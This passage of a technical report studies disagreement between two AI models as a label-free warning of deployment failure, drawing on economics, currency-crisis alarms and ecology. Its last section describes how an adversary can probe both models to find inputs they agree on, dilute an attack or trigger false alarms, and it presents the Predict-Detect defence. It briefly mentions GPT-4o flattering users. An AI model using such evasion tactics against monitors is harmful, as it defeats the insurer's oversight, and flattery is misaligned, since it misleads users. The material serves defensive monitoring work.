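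$$T = 1 - \frac{|b - w|}{100}.$$

$T$ is 0.9 if 45% answer "better" and 35% "worse", and 0.4 if 10% answer "better" and 70% "worse". The researchers combined five such questions into one index, which tended to be higher in expansions. Its correlation with a standard measure of economic uncertainty was −0.62, so consumers tended to agree more when the economy was harder to predict.

Gambetti and colleagues used data from 1979 to 2019 to separate rises in uncertainty by whether consumers agreed or disagreed. Industrial production and employment fell substantially and stayed down when uncertainty rose and consumers agreed, but there was no such fall when they disagreed. The researchers estimated that 45% of the episodes of high uncertainty did not harm the economy.

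Their explanation is that everyone notices a large common shock. In their model, each person sees the shock plus some private noise. If the typical shock has size $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and the noise has size $\sigma_v$, disagreement is

$$D = 1 - \left|1 - 2\Phi\left(-\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon}{\sigma_v}\right)\right|.$$

When the shock and the noise are equally large, $D$ is about 0.32. If the shock doubles, $D$ falls to about 0.05, because hardly anyone's private noise is large enough to make bad news look good. If the noise doubles instead, $D$ rises to about 0.62.

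Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 raised uncertainty, and several days later the Federal Reserve published a statement about the economy. Some households answered a survey before the statement and some after it. Those who answered afterwards disagreed less about inflation and cut their spending plans more. This separate test supports the link between agreement and caution, although the statement may have affected spending in other ways.

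Part of the conflict with the forecaster studies comes from how disagreement is measured. The consumer index records only the direction of each household's answer. If every household answers "worse", the index shows no disagreement, even if some expect a mild slowdown and others a collapse. Forecasters give numbers, so the same mixture of views would produce a wide spread. The insurer could have the same problem. If one model puts the chance of fraud at 55% and the other at 95%, both send the claim to an investigator, so the disagreement rate doesn't reflect the 40-point gap.

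More recently, Morley, Tian and Wang (2026) found in *Disagreement over the Nature of Macroeconomic Shocks* that most professional forecasters revise their forecasts in rational directions. They used the revisions to measure disagreement about the kind of shock that had hit the economy. For instance, if two forecasters both lower their growth forecasts, but one raises the inflation forecast and the other cuts it, they probably disagree about why growth will slow.

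### The signals approach

Research on currency crises has dealt more directly with how to turn an indicator into an alarm. In a currency crisis, a country's exchange rate collapses, or its central bank spends a large part of its foreign reserves to prevent that. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a warning system that became a standard benchmark.

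The system tracks monthly indicators, such as export growth and how far the exchange rate has moved from its trend. Each indicator has a threshold, set at a percentile of the country's own past values, and crossing it signals that a crisis may occur within 24 months. In *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* (Edison, 2000), for example, export growth gives a signal when it falls into the lowest 10% of its past values. For Thailand, that meant a fall in exports of more than 4.5% over a year, and for Mexico, more than 6.5%.

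Every month then belongs in one of four cells.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A: correct warning | B: false alarm |
| No signal | C: missed warning | D: correct silence |

The noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{B/(B+D)}{A/(A+C)}.$$

The ratio is the false alarm rate divided by the detection rate, both counted by month. An indicator that signals as often in calm times as before crises has a ratio of 1 and is useless. For each indicator, Kaminsky and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest ratio.

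The ratio can favour an indicator that hardly ever signals. In Edison's data for 28 countries, the exchange rate's deviation from trend had the best ratio, but Edison ranked it only 15th by the share of crises that it signalled at least once beforehand. It signalled for long stretches before some crises and not at all before many others.

The approach also says little about timing, because a signal counts as correct whether the crisis comes next month or in two years.

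### How the warnings did on new crises

The Asian crisis of 1997 was an unusually clean test of warning models, since several had been designed before it began. In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how useful three of them would have been for predicting the crisis in late 1996. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third, the signals approach, did better but still not well.

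Berg and Pattillo applied a version of it that combines the indicators into a single probability of crisis. This version weights each signal by the inverse of its indicator's noise-to-signal ratio, so a signal from an indicator with a ratio of 0.25 gets four times the weight of one with a ratio of 1. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995 and tested the predictions from May 1995 onwards. The table shows the results for two cut-offs. Each observation is one country in one month, and the last two rows are calculated from the counts.

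| | Alarm above 25% probability | Alarm above 50% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings (A) | 31 | 5 |
| False alarms (B) | 52 | 1 |
| Missed warnings (C) | 91 | 117 |
| Correct silences (D) | 286 | 337 |
| Detection rate | 25% | 4% |
| Share of alarms that were false | 63% | 17% |
| False alarm rate | 15% | 0.3% |
| Noise-to-signal ratio | 0.61 | 0.07 |

At the lower cut-off, the system missed three-quarters of the months that preceded a crisis, and most of its alarms were false. It still did better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of the months with an alarm and 24% of those without one. The 122 months before crises are much weaker evidence than 122 separate trials, because up to 24 of them can belong to the same crisis.

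The higher cut-off has by far the better noise-to-signal ratio, even though the alarm then missed 96% of the months it should have caught. An alternative described by Boonman, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data*, adds the two error rates together:

$$\frac{C}{A+C} + \frac{B}{B+D}.$$

On this measure, lower is better and an alarm that never fires scores 1. The 25% cut-off scores 0.90 and the 50% cut-off 0.96, so the ranking reverses, and both are only slightly better than no alarm at all. Which measure to use depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and a government or an insurer cannot get that from a formula.

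The signals approach was better at identifying vulnerable countries than at predicting when crises would occur. Its probabilities for 1996 explained 28% of the variation in countries' rankings by crisis severity in 1997.

Edison's results for individual countries were just as mixed. Six of Thailand's indicators were signalling in May and June 1997, just before the July devaluation that set off the crisis. Few signalled for Indonesia, which then had one of the major crises. India had one of the higher crisis probabilities at the end of 1996 but avoided a crisis. In Brazil, at least two indicators signalled every month from December 1995, but the country didn't abandon its exchange rate peg until January 1999, about three years after the first signals. Edison concluded that the system is useful for diagnosis but can't replace ordinary monitoring of each country.

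Edison also found that the list of past crises could change when new data were added. Edison defines a crisis as a month in which an index of pressure on the currency is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average. With data up to April 1995, Malaysia had five crises. After Edison added the years to 1999, the collapse of 1997 raised the average and the standard deviation so much that the earlier five no longer qualified. An insurer that defines an incident by standard deviations from the past could lose earlier incidents from its records in the same way after one very bad month.

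Governments revise economic data for years, and researchers usually test warning systems on the revised figures, which nobody had when a warning would have been needed. In a later test, Boonman and colleagues fitted two common types of system to data from 15 emerging economies for 1991 to 2010, then predicted crises from 2011 to 2017. The systems did worse when they used the indicator forecasts available at the time than when they used the latest revised data. Published results therefore probably overstate how well such systems would have worked in practice.

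A warning can also count as a false alarm because a government acted on it and prevented the crisis. Boonman and colleagues note that the economist Matthieu Bussière called this an "impossibility theorem". A warning can also cause a crisis if investors respond by selling the currency. Berg and Pattillo add that a warning system may stop working once it is published, because governments start to watch the indicators it uses.

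### Indicators that treat calm as a danger

Some financial indicators warn of trouble when markets move together or hardly move at all. Kritzman, Li, Page and Rigobon proposed one of these, the absorption ratio, in *Principal Components as a Measure of Systemic Risk* (2011). It is the share of the total variation in many assets' returns that a small number of common factors can account for:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j^2}.$$

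Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of asset $j$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the $i$-th largest common factor found by principal component analysis. For ten equally volatile assets, the largest factor alone accounts for 28% of the variation if every pair has a correlation of 0.2, and 73% if the correlation rises to 0.7.

Kritzman and colleagues argue that tightly coupled markets are fragile because bad news spreads through them faster and further. They found that sharp rises in the absorption ratio, their measure of this coupling, preceded most of the largest falls in American share prices. They present the ratio as a measure of fragility, not a forecast, because markets can stay tightly coupled for a long time without crashing.

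Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, used about two centuries of data from many countries to test whether the volatility of share prices predicts crises. Departures of volatility from its trend predicted crises, but its level didn't. Banking crises became more likely after unusually low volatility, and stock market crises after unusually low or unusually high volatility. Currency crises showed no link. The proposed reason is that people take more risk when markets seem safe. Lending grew after calm periods, which left banks more exposed when conditions changed.

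Both findings resemble the problem of correlated errors between AI models, though the absorption ratio does so only partly. Investors want their assets to move independently, whereas an insurer wants both of its models to find the same fraudulent claims. The two models' fraud scores may move together because both models are accurate. The insurer needs labeled claims to distinguish shared accuracy from shared error.

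The low-volatility finding depends on how people respond to calm, so it may also apply to the people who run AI systems. After a year of steady low disagreement, an insurer might cut its random audits or let the models settle larger claims. The models would be no worse, but a shared mistake would cost more and take longer to find. No study appears to have tested whether operators of AI systems relax their checks in this way. A simple precaution is to keep the number of audited claims fixed even when disagreement stays low.

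### What carries over to AI models

The most important difference is that economic forecasters predict the future, while the insurer's models judge current claims. Forecasters can disagree about next year's growth while this year's figures still look fine, so their disagreement can rise before a recession. If the insurer's claims haven't changed yet, nothing new would make two frozen models disagree. The forecaster studies therefore lend little support to the hope that disagreement between classifiers will rise before their errors do. They are more relevant to a scheme in which the insurer uses several models to forecast something like next quarter's fraud rate.

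Another reason for caution is that the spread of forecasts may be informative partly because forecasters protect their reputations by keeping their worries out of the average forecast. If so, the result may not hold for models, which have no careers to protect. Two claims models do resemble forecasters in another respect. Dovern and colleagues cite work by Patton and Timmermann which concludes that forecasters disagree more because of their prior beliefs than because they have different information. Similarly, the two models usually read the same file and differ only in what they learned earlier.

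With 5,000 claims a week, the insurer can measure disagreement much more precisely than economists can with a survey of 30 forecasters. But it may have only one or two failures in several years, which is too few to show whether a rise in disagreement warns of failure, and more claims don't help with this. Kaminsky and colleagues dealt with a similar shortage by pooling crises from about 20 countries. Companies that run similar models could pool their incidents too. However, Edison found that some indicators worked noticeably better in Latin America than in Asia, so a threshold that suits one company may not suit another.

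Unlike economists, AI operators can also save a model and run it again on old inputs, or add forged invoices to a copy of last month's claims and see whether disagreement rises. The disagreement rate is available immediately and, unlike GDP, isn't revised later. Hindsight can still distort the test if someone chooses the reference model or the threshold after seeing which incidents occurred.

They can also avoid much of the problem that acting on a warning changes the outcome. Suppose the insurer responds to an alarm by sending all claims to human investigators. The losses never happen, and the alarm looks false. But if the model keeps assessing the same claims without its decisions taking effect, the insurer can compare those decisions with the investigators' findings and learn how many mistakes the model would have made. A central bank that has defended its currency can't observe what would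 have happened if it hadn't.

In economics, wide disagreement among forecasters is a bad sign, but so is agreement among consumers when uncertainty is high. Someone looking back after a failure could therefore find a precedent for treating either a rise or a fall in disagreement as a warning, so an operator should also decide in advance what counts as one. A two-sided alarm, such as the one in MD3, is legitimate if its limits are fixed beforehand, but the operator has to count false alarms on both sides.

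## Does disagreement rise before a failure or only with it?

Suppose a chain of garages starts to pad its repair bills. The first padded bills reach the insurer on 1 March, and by 1 April enough have arrived to push the deployed model's error rate above the insurer's limit. The insurer pays approved claims after three days. The first complaints come in May and the labels in October. An alarm on 20 March would come before the error rate passes the limit. One on 2 April would come after that, but still in time to stop some payments and six months before the labels.

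"Early" can therefore mean before errors increase, before labels or complaints reveal them, or before they cause harm.

The evidence is strongest that disagreement can raise an alarm before labels arrive. Disagreement only has to rise along with the errors to do this, and detectors tested on abrupt harmful shifts often needed no more than 200 inputs. At 1,000 claims per working day, the insurer receives that many in a morning, while the labels take months. An alarm can come much less far ahead of complaints, since users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days.

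Whether an alarm comes before the harm depends partly on how often the operator checks and how soon the model's outputs are used. Suppose an update makes the insurer's model wrong on an extra 4% of claims. A daily check that catches the change on the first evening does so after about 40 extra mistakes, and the insurer can still stop all 40 payments. A weekly check would catch it after about 200, when some of the money would already be gone. Mougan Navarro places monitoring without labels after the model has made its predictions but before they reach anyone. A chatbot's answers reach the customer immediately, so an alarm based on a day's traffic can only limit the damage.

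There is hardly any evidence that disagreement rises before errors do. No published study appears to have shown it for AI models on live traffic, and some of the best tests for harmful shifts are unlikely to show it. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* both limit the chance of an alarm in a stream whose average error rate never passes a set level. Until the error rate passes that level, the data look the same as data from such a stream, so the guarantee also makes an earlier alarm unlikely. In the earlier simulation with a language model, an alarm after the harder prompts arrived and before the error rate passed the limit would have been very useful, but the method's guarantee makes one improbable.

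### How disagreement could rise first

A new kind of request may become common gradually. Suppose the two claims models disagree on half of all solar-panel claims and 6% of other claims, and the deployed model gets half of the solar-panel claims and 5% of the others wrong. At 5,000 claims a week, a disagreement rate of about 7% is high enough to trigger an alarm. Disagreement reaches that rate when solar panels make up 2.3% of claims, and the error rate is then only 6%. If the insurer defines failure as a 10% error rate, the model fails when solar panels reach 11% of claims. If their share doubles every month, the alarm comes a little over two months before the failure. But errors are already rising when the alarm goes off, so it is early only if the insurer tolerates some increase in errors.

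Disagreement can rise before errors do if inputs drift towards a decision boundary, the point at which a model switches from one answer to another. Suppose the deployed model sends repair bills above £20,000 to an investigator, and the reference model does so above £10,000. Honest bills slowly grow as building costs rise.

| | Start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with honest bills of £10,000 to £20,000 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
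| Share of claims with honest bills above £20,000 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Rise in disagreement since the start | 0 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Rise in the deployed model's errors since the start | 0 points | 0 points | 10 points |

Disagreement rises two years before the errors do. It doesn't rise again when the errors arrive, because both models then make the same mistake. Disagreement rises early only because the reference model fails first. If the insurer swapped the two models, the errors and the disagreement would start together. And if building costs levelled off when typical bills reached £15,000, the alarm would go off but no failure would follow.

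An abrupt update gives no such lead, because the new version replaces the old one between one request and the next. The same is true when a provider silently changes a hosted model. An operator who controls the update can create a lead by running both versions on the same requests before the switch. Giving the new version 1% of live traffic first is much slower. At 5,000 claims a week, the new version would take 20 weeks to receive 1,000 claims.

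### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have looked for general signs that a system is about to change abruptly. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) credits Scheffer and colleagues (2009) with foundational work on the best-known candidate, critical slowing down, the theory that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. For example, a shallow lake can stay clear for years while nutrients build up, then suddenly turn murky. Before it does, a storm that stirs up mud might cloud the water for a month instead of a week.

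Let $x_t$ be the lake's departure from its normal state at time $t$. In the simplest model, a fraction $\varphi$ of each departure remains at the next measurement, and new random disturbances $\varepsilon_t$ with variance $\sigma^2$ keep arriving:

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}.$$

Slower recovery brings $\varphi$ closer to 1. This raises the lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each measurement and the next), which equals $\varphi$ in this model. It also raises the variance, because the effects of old disturbances last longer and add to those of new ones. If $\varphi$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. An observer could watch for both signs without knowing how the lake works.

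Some experiments support the theory. Boettiger and colleagues cite laboratory populations of yeast and cyanobacteria that recovered more slowly as researchers pushed them towards collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the lake approached its tipping point.

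However, abrupt changes can happen without any slowing down. A large outside shock gives no warning, and in one model that Boettiger and colleagues discuss, the variance of a prey population falls as extinction approaches. Slowing down can also occur when no abrupt change is coming. Kefi et al. (2013) found it in systems that were becoming more sensitive to disturbance, whether or not the coming change was catastrophic. *Illusions of Criticality* (Troude, Lera and colleagues, 2024) shows that some stable systems can produce the full set of warning signs with no tipping point nearby.

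A signal appears only if the measured variable reflects the part of the system that is slowing down, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026). Stable movements in other parts can hide the signal, so *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) warns against treating a missing signal as evidence of safety.

Warning indicators have performed poorly on field data. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) examined long plankton records from nine lakes. Only 4 of the 18 series for total plant or animal plankton showed the pattern expected of a true tipping point, and most warning indicators did no better than chance.

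Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, recorded temperatures in ten honeybee hives. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while five treated hives survived. Rising variance had an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of 0.32 with daily averages and 0.53 with readings every 20 minutes, and rising autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. A fall in average temperature did slightly better, at 0.57 and 0.66, but with only five hives in each group, even 0.66 could easily be chance. In simulations, the researchers found no lasting, statistically significant signal within a year of data, however often they sampled. With much longer records, a signal emerged after about 1,600 days.

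Critical slowing down would apply to an AI deployment only if feedback held the deployment in one of two states, pressure on it built slowly, and it recovered from frequent small disturbances. The disagreement rate would also have to reflect that recovery, and the operator would need a long series of frequent measurements.

Two frozen models don't meet these conditions. Their answers to today's claims don't depend on yesterday's answers, so they have no disturbance to recover from. If the disagreement rate becomes more correlated from day to day, changes in the traffic are the cause. The rate's variance can also rise simply because the rate itself rises. Sampling noise in a rate $D$ measured over $m$ requests has variance $D(1-D)/m$, so an increase in $D$ from 6% to 10% raises that variance by about 60% even if nothing is slowing down.

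The theory might apply to systems with real feedback, such as Vaid's networks of agents that copy cheating from their neighbours, or a claims model that retrains on its own decisions. An operator could look for slower recovery after one agent cheats. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

### Where to set the threshold

For two frozen models, the operator has to rely on the level of disagreement. With a normal rate of 6%, a common rule is to raise the alarm at three standard errors above it:

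$$0.06 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{n}}.$$

The disagreement rate that triggers an alarm is about 7% for a batch of 5,000 requests, 8.3% for 1,000 and 11% for 200. If the true rate rises to 10%, a check on 1,000 requests detects the rise about 97% of the time, while a check on 200 detects it less than a third of the time. Smaller batches allow more frequent checks, but each check reliably detects only larger changes.

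The formula assumes that the true rate is constant in normal times, but it may vary with weekends, weather or holidays. If its normal week-to-week standard deviation is one percentage point, the threshold for 5,000 requests should be about 9.2% instead of 7%, and collecting more requests would hardly lower the threshold. The operator should therefore base the threshold on how much the rate varied in past weeks when nothing was wrong.

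A change in the mix of traffic can exceed even a careful threshold. Suppose the models disagree on 24% of hard requests and 4% of easy ones, and hard requests grow from 10% to 30% of the traffic:

$$0.1 \times 24\% + 0.9 \times 4\% = 6\%, \qquad 0.3 \times 24\% + 0.7 \times 4\% = 10\%.$$

The alarm goes off although neither model has changed. The shift is harmless if only the reference model errs more often on hard requests. If the deployed model does too, its overall error rate has risen. The operator can remove the effect of the mix by applying this week's disagreement rates for hard and easy requests to their old shares, which gives 6% again.

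The period the operator compares with also matters. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) points out that if the reference data keep growing, they come to include inputs from after a change, which make later inputs look normal. A rolling baseline has a similar problem with a gradual rise. If disagreement rises by 0.2 points a week, each week is only 0.5 points above the average of the previous four, so it may never set off an alarm that requires a one-point jump. With a fixed baseline of 6%, the same rise would reach 7% and set off the alarm after five weeks.

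### Checking continuously

Repeating a test makes a false alarm more likely. With a 5% false alarm rate and independent weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) calls this a fundamental trap, because any fixed-sample test will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if repeated forever. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured the problem on simulated streams of scores from an AI judge. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated at every new observation, gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

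Sequential tests solve this by accumulating evidence in a way that allows for constant checking. One way to understand them is as a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the insurer starts with an imaginary £1. After each request, it multiplies its stake by 1.667 if the two models disagree and by 0.957 if they agree. At a disagreement rate of 6%, the average multiplier is

$$0.06 \times 1.667 + 0.94 \times 0.957 = 1,$$

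so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever turns £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the insurer looks. If the rate has risen to 10%, the stake typically grows by about 1.2% per request and reaches £20 after roughly 250 requests.

The bet is slow to detect a change after a long quiet period, because the stake shrinks by about 1% per claim while nothing is wrong. After 5,000 quiet claims, a rise in disagreement to 10% would need more than 4,000 further claims just to bring the stake back to £1. The CUSUM chart, a standard tool in quality control, fixes this by resetting the stake to £1 whenever it falls below that. The operator gives up the promise about all future time and controls the average gap between false alarms instead. If the insurer sets the target at £260,000, false alarms come on average no more than once in 260,000 claims, or about once a year. A rise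 to 10% still triggers an alarm after roughly 1,000 claims, or one working day.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues try to monitor the error rate itself with the protection of a sequential test, but without labels. They train a second model to predict the size of the deployed model's error on each input. Using old labelled data, they choose a cut-off so that at least 80% of the inputs it flags have large errors. In deployment, they count flagged inputs, subtract the share of false flags seen in the old data, and compute a lower limit on the rate of large errors that holds at all times with high probability. They raise an alarm when this limit exceeds the old rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

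The guarantee depends on false flags not becoming more common than they were in the old data. This assumption held about half the time in the researchers' experiments. When it didn't, false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point.

The largest test on natural shifts used American census data. For each state, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The change began at step 3,300, and the average alarm came 427 inputs later. That is not early in the strictest sense, but it is probably months before an insurer would have labels.

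Amoukou and colleagues say that any score correlated with error could replace the trained error predictor, so disagreement with a reference model could in principle serve as the flag, though they didn't test this. The guarantee would then depend on the assumption that disagreement doesn't become more common on correctly handled claims, which fails when harmless but hard requests increase. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring* avoids the assumption by adding a few true labels in every round.

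Both methods also track the average error rate since monitoring began, which makes them slow to detect a change after a long quiet period. If the error rate jumps by 4 points after 50 normal weeks, the average takes about 17 weeks to rise by 1 point. An operator who wants to catch recent changes should restart the test regularly and set a stricter limit each time, because every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

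### How many alarms would be real?

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose an insurer checks disagreement every day, and a warning would be justified on 20 days of the year. With a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the insurer would get 12 correct warnings and about 17 false alarms a year.

| | 5% false alarm rate | 1% false alarm rate |
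|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms (60% of 20 days) | 12 | 12 |
| False alarms (from the other 345 days) | 17.25 | 3.45 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 41% | 78% |

With only two warning days in the year, 6% of the alarms would be real at the higher false alarm rate and 25% at the lower one. Reducing false alarms often helps more than catching a few more failures, but it usually requires a higher threshold, which delays the alarm.

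As with warnings of currency crises, the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the consequences of each alarm and of a missed failure. Seventeen false alarms a year are worth accepting to prevent one large loss if checking each alarm takes an investigator half a day, but probably not if every alarm stops all payments.

### A study that could measure lead time

The hive experiment shows that such a study needs to record when the failure happens. Some warnings appeared several weeks before the hives' temperature pattern changed, but Proverbio and colleagues couldn't say how long before the collapse the warnings came, because they didn't know exactly when the colonies died.

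A company that has stored its past requests could run those from the months around known incidents through a frozen copy of its deployed model and a reference model. Before looking at the results, it would fix the alarm threshold, the definition of failure and how early an alarm can come and still count. It would then date the start of the rise in errors, the first complaint, the arrival of the labels and the first harm, and measure the alarm's lead over each.

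Dating a rise in errors takes many labels. If the error rate jumps from 4% to 8%, the increase would exceed three standard errors on the first day with a random sample of 300 labelled claims a day. With 50 a day, it would be only 1.4 standard errors, and the uncertainty about when the rise began could be longer than the time between the rise in disagreement and the rise in errors.

The study would also need ordinary periods for comparison. At a daily false alarm rate of 5%, there is a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in any 30 days, so most failures would appear to have a warning in the month before them. Even at 1%, the chance is 26%. The researchers should therefore ask whether alarms are more common before failures than before randomly chosen dates. They should also pool incidents from several companies, include harmless changes such as a new phone app, and compare disagreement with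 signals that are easier to compute, such as the deployed model's own confidence.

Researchers could start sooner by adding new kinds of claim to old traffic in slowly increasing amounts. They would know exactly when the change began, but the experiment couldn't show how often real changes start gradually.

### After an alarm

The quickest check is to run both models again on a saved set of old claims. If they disagree on those claims more often than they used to, at least one model has changed. If the rate hasn't changed, the new traffic is causing the rise in disagreement.

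A fixed set of human-labelled examples can also show which model changed. Li regularly sends such examples to an AI judge that monitors another system. Because the examples and labels stay the same, growing disagreement between the judge and the labels means the judge has changed. After an alarm about the monitored system, one version of the method waits up to 300 more items before attributing the alarm to that system, in case the examples show that the judge has changed. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another as the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the monitored system. With a stricter instruction to the judge, it was right in 110 of 120 runs.

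If the models haven't changed, the insurer should split the disagreement rate by type of claim. In Li's tests, a mild fault confined to one topic never set off an alarm when all topics were pooled, even when 30% of the items went to the expensive judge. Monitoring each topic separately found it with the same budget. But more categories mean more chances of a false alarm, so Li raises the evidence required for each one in proportion to the number of categories.

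The next step is to label a sample, and disputed claims deserve a larger share of the labels than of the traffic. Suppose the models disagree on 10% of claims. Investigators check 100 disputed claims and find the deployed model wrong on 60. They also check 300 claims on which the models agree and find 3 mistakes. The estimated error rate is

$$0.10 \times 60\% + 0.90 \times 1\% = 6.9\%,$$

with a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 1.3 points for 400 claims chosen at random. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies the same principle to a sequential test. It allows the operator to favour some prompts for labelling, then gives the labels of those prompts less weight so that the choice doesn't bias the result.

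If the error rate has risen, the insurer still needs to find the cause. The change may have started well before there was enough evidence to trigger the alarm, so the alarm date doesn't reliably show when it began. Farran's monitor, which tracks calibration and requires the true outcomes, estimates the date of the change separately. The insurer can compare that date with records of software updates, new sales channels and changes to the data pipeline.

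A small change in the data can do more damage than a large one. Leest and colleagues note that losing a whole group of columns may have little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating one important feature can do serious harm. They recommend reproducing each suspected fault on old labelled data to measure how much it reduces accuracy. The insurer can then repair the most damaging fault first and send the affected claims to human investigators in the meantime.

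## How could an adversary exploit or silence the signal?

A fraud ring can respond to the insurer's monitoring, unlike storms and court rulings. If the ring learns that investigators look at claims on which two models disagree, it will try to submit claims on which the models agree. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call this adversarial drift. Only the malicious inputs change, and how they change depends on the model the attacker is trying to fool.

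An adversary may also want the alarm to go off.

| Aim | What the adversary does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep disagreement low during an attack | Sends inputs that fool both models, or dilutes the attack with easy requests | Some way to learn how both models respond, or a lot of traffic |
| Cause false alarms | Sends or spreads harmless inputs on which the models differ | Some knowledge of what makes the models differ |
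| Shift the baseline | Raises disagreement slowly, or in a repeating pattern | A steady share of traffic and knowledge of how the operator sets the baseline |
| Provoke a costly response | Sets off an alarm to force retraining, a backlog or a switch to a weaker model | The means to cause a false alarm, and knowledge of what the operator does next |

An adversary usually needs far fewer inputs to set off a false alarm than to hide a real rise in disagreement. With 5,000 insurance claims a week, a normal disagreement rate of 6% and an alarm at 7%, an adversary can trigger the alarm by adding 54 disputed claims. But if an attack has already raised the rate to 10%, the adversary would have to add more than 2,100 claims on which the models agree to bring it back below 7%. Adding that many is hard with insurance claims, because each needs a policy, but easy with free chatbot requests. An operator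 can counter this dilution by also tracking the number of disagreements, which stays at 500 however many undisputed claims are added.

### Learning where the models agree

Sethi and Kantardzic simulate an attacker that, like any customer, can only submit inputs and see whether the system accepts them. It starts by mixing a few trial inputs into normal traffic. It then trains its own models on the system's answers, discards the trial inputs on which those models disagree, and bases the real attack on the rest.

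An attacker can defeat MD3, a detector that tracks the share of uncertain inputs, by changing many features at once. Models that rely on different features are then wrong but still agree.

A common way to make a classifier harder to fool is to have it use as many informative features as possible. Sethi and Kantardzic argue that this also lets a patient attacker learn what a legitimate input looks like in every respect. In their example, the legitimate input has the value 1 for two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the malicious one has 0 for both. If the classifier uses both features, the attacker can find out by trial that both matter and submit (1, 1). This is identical to the legitimate input, so no detector that uses only these features could tell them apart.

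If the public classifier uses only $X_1$, it accepts both (1, 0) and (1, 1). This makes it easier to fool, but probing it cannot reveal that $X_2$ matters. A hidden classifier that uses only $X_2$ rejects (1, 0), so the two models disagree. An attacker who chose $X_2$ at random would cause a disagreement about half the time.

### The Predict-Detect design

Sethi and Kantardzic turn this idea into a monitoring system called Predict-Detect. The operator does the following:

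1. Rank the features by how well each one separates the two classes in the training data, then deal them out alternately into two sets.
2. Train a public model on one set and a hidden model on the other. Both models receive the whole input, but during training a constant replaces the features that belong to the other model, so each learns to ignore them.
3. Measure how often the two models disagree on held-out parts of the training data. This gives a normal rate and its standard deviation.
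4. For each live input, return only the public model's answer and update a running disagreement rate.
5. If that rate moves too far from normal, have experts label the next $N$ inputs.
6. If accuracy on those inputs has fallen significantly, retrain both models and measure the normal rate again.

The running rate is a weighted average like MD3's, but it counts disagreements between the public and hidden models instead of uncertain inputs. In the main tests, $N$ was 500, each new input had a weight of $1/N$, and the alarm went off when the rate was more than three standard deviations from normal in either direction.

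### Detection results and labelling cost

Existing datasets don't contain attacks on a newly trained classifier, so Sethi and Kantardzic simulated them. They used records of mouse movements by people and bots (26 features), phishing and genuine web pages (46 features), handwritten 0s and 8s (16 features), and artificial data (10 features). They turned each dataset into a stream of 20,000 inputs, half of them malicious. The simulated attacker began probing the classifier after 1,000 inputs and attacking it after 10,000.

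The table shows average accuracy over the whole stream, with the share of inputs that needed labels in brackets. After an attack, Predict-Detect can keep the same two sets of features or rank the features again and form new sets.

| Data | Model never updated | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same sets | Predict-Detect, new sets | Every input labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 74.2% | 74.2% | 85.4% (5%) | 93.7% (2.5%) | 95.7% |
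| Mouse movements | 74.3% | 73.9% | 97.4% (2.5%) | 96.5% (2.5%) | 97.7% |
| Web pages | 68.9% | 68.5% | 90.1% (4.2%) | 91.3% (2.5%) | 93.8% |
| Digits | 71.9% | 71.7% | 91.8% (2.5%) | 92.9% (2.5%) | 95.6% |

MD3 missed all four attacks, and Predict-Detect caught them all. In longer streams with five attacks each, MD3 signalled only 4 changes for 20 attacks. Predict-Detect signalled 20 changes with new sets and 24 with the same sets, so at least four of the 24 were false alarms. It needed labels for 5% of inputs with new sets and 6% with the same sets.

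These percentages depend on how often the alarm goes off. In the longer streams, each alarm required 1,000 labels, so an attacker who can trigger false alarms can make the operator collect as many labels as the attacker likes.

The streams also contained far more malicious inputs than an insurer would see. If 2% of claims are bogus, and all of them start to fool the public model but not the hidden one, disagreement rises by 2 points. If half of them fool the hidden model too, disagreement rises by only 1 point, which could be normal weekly variation.

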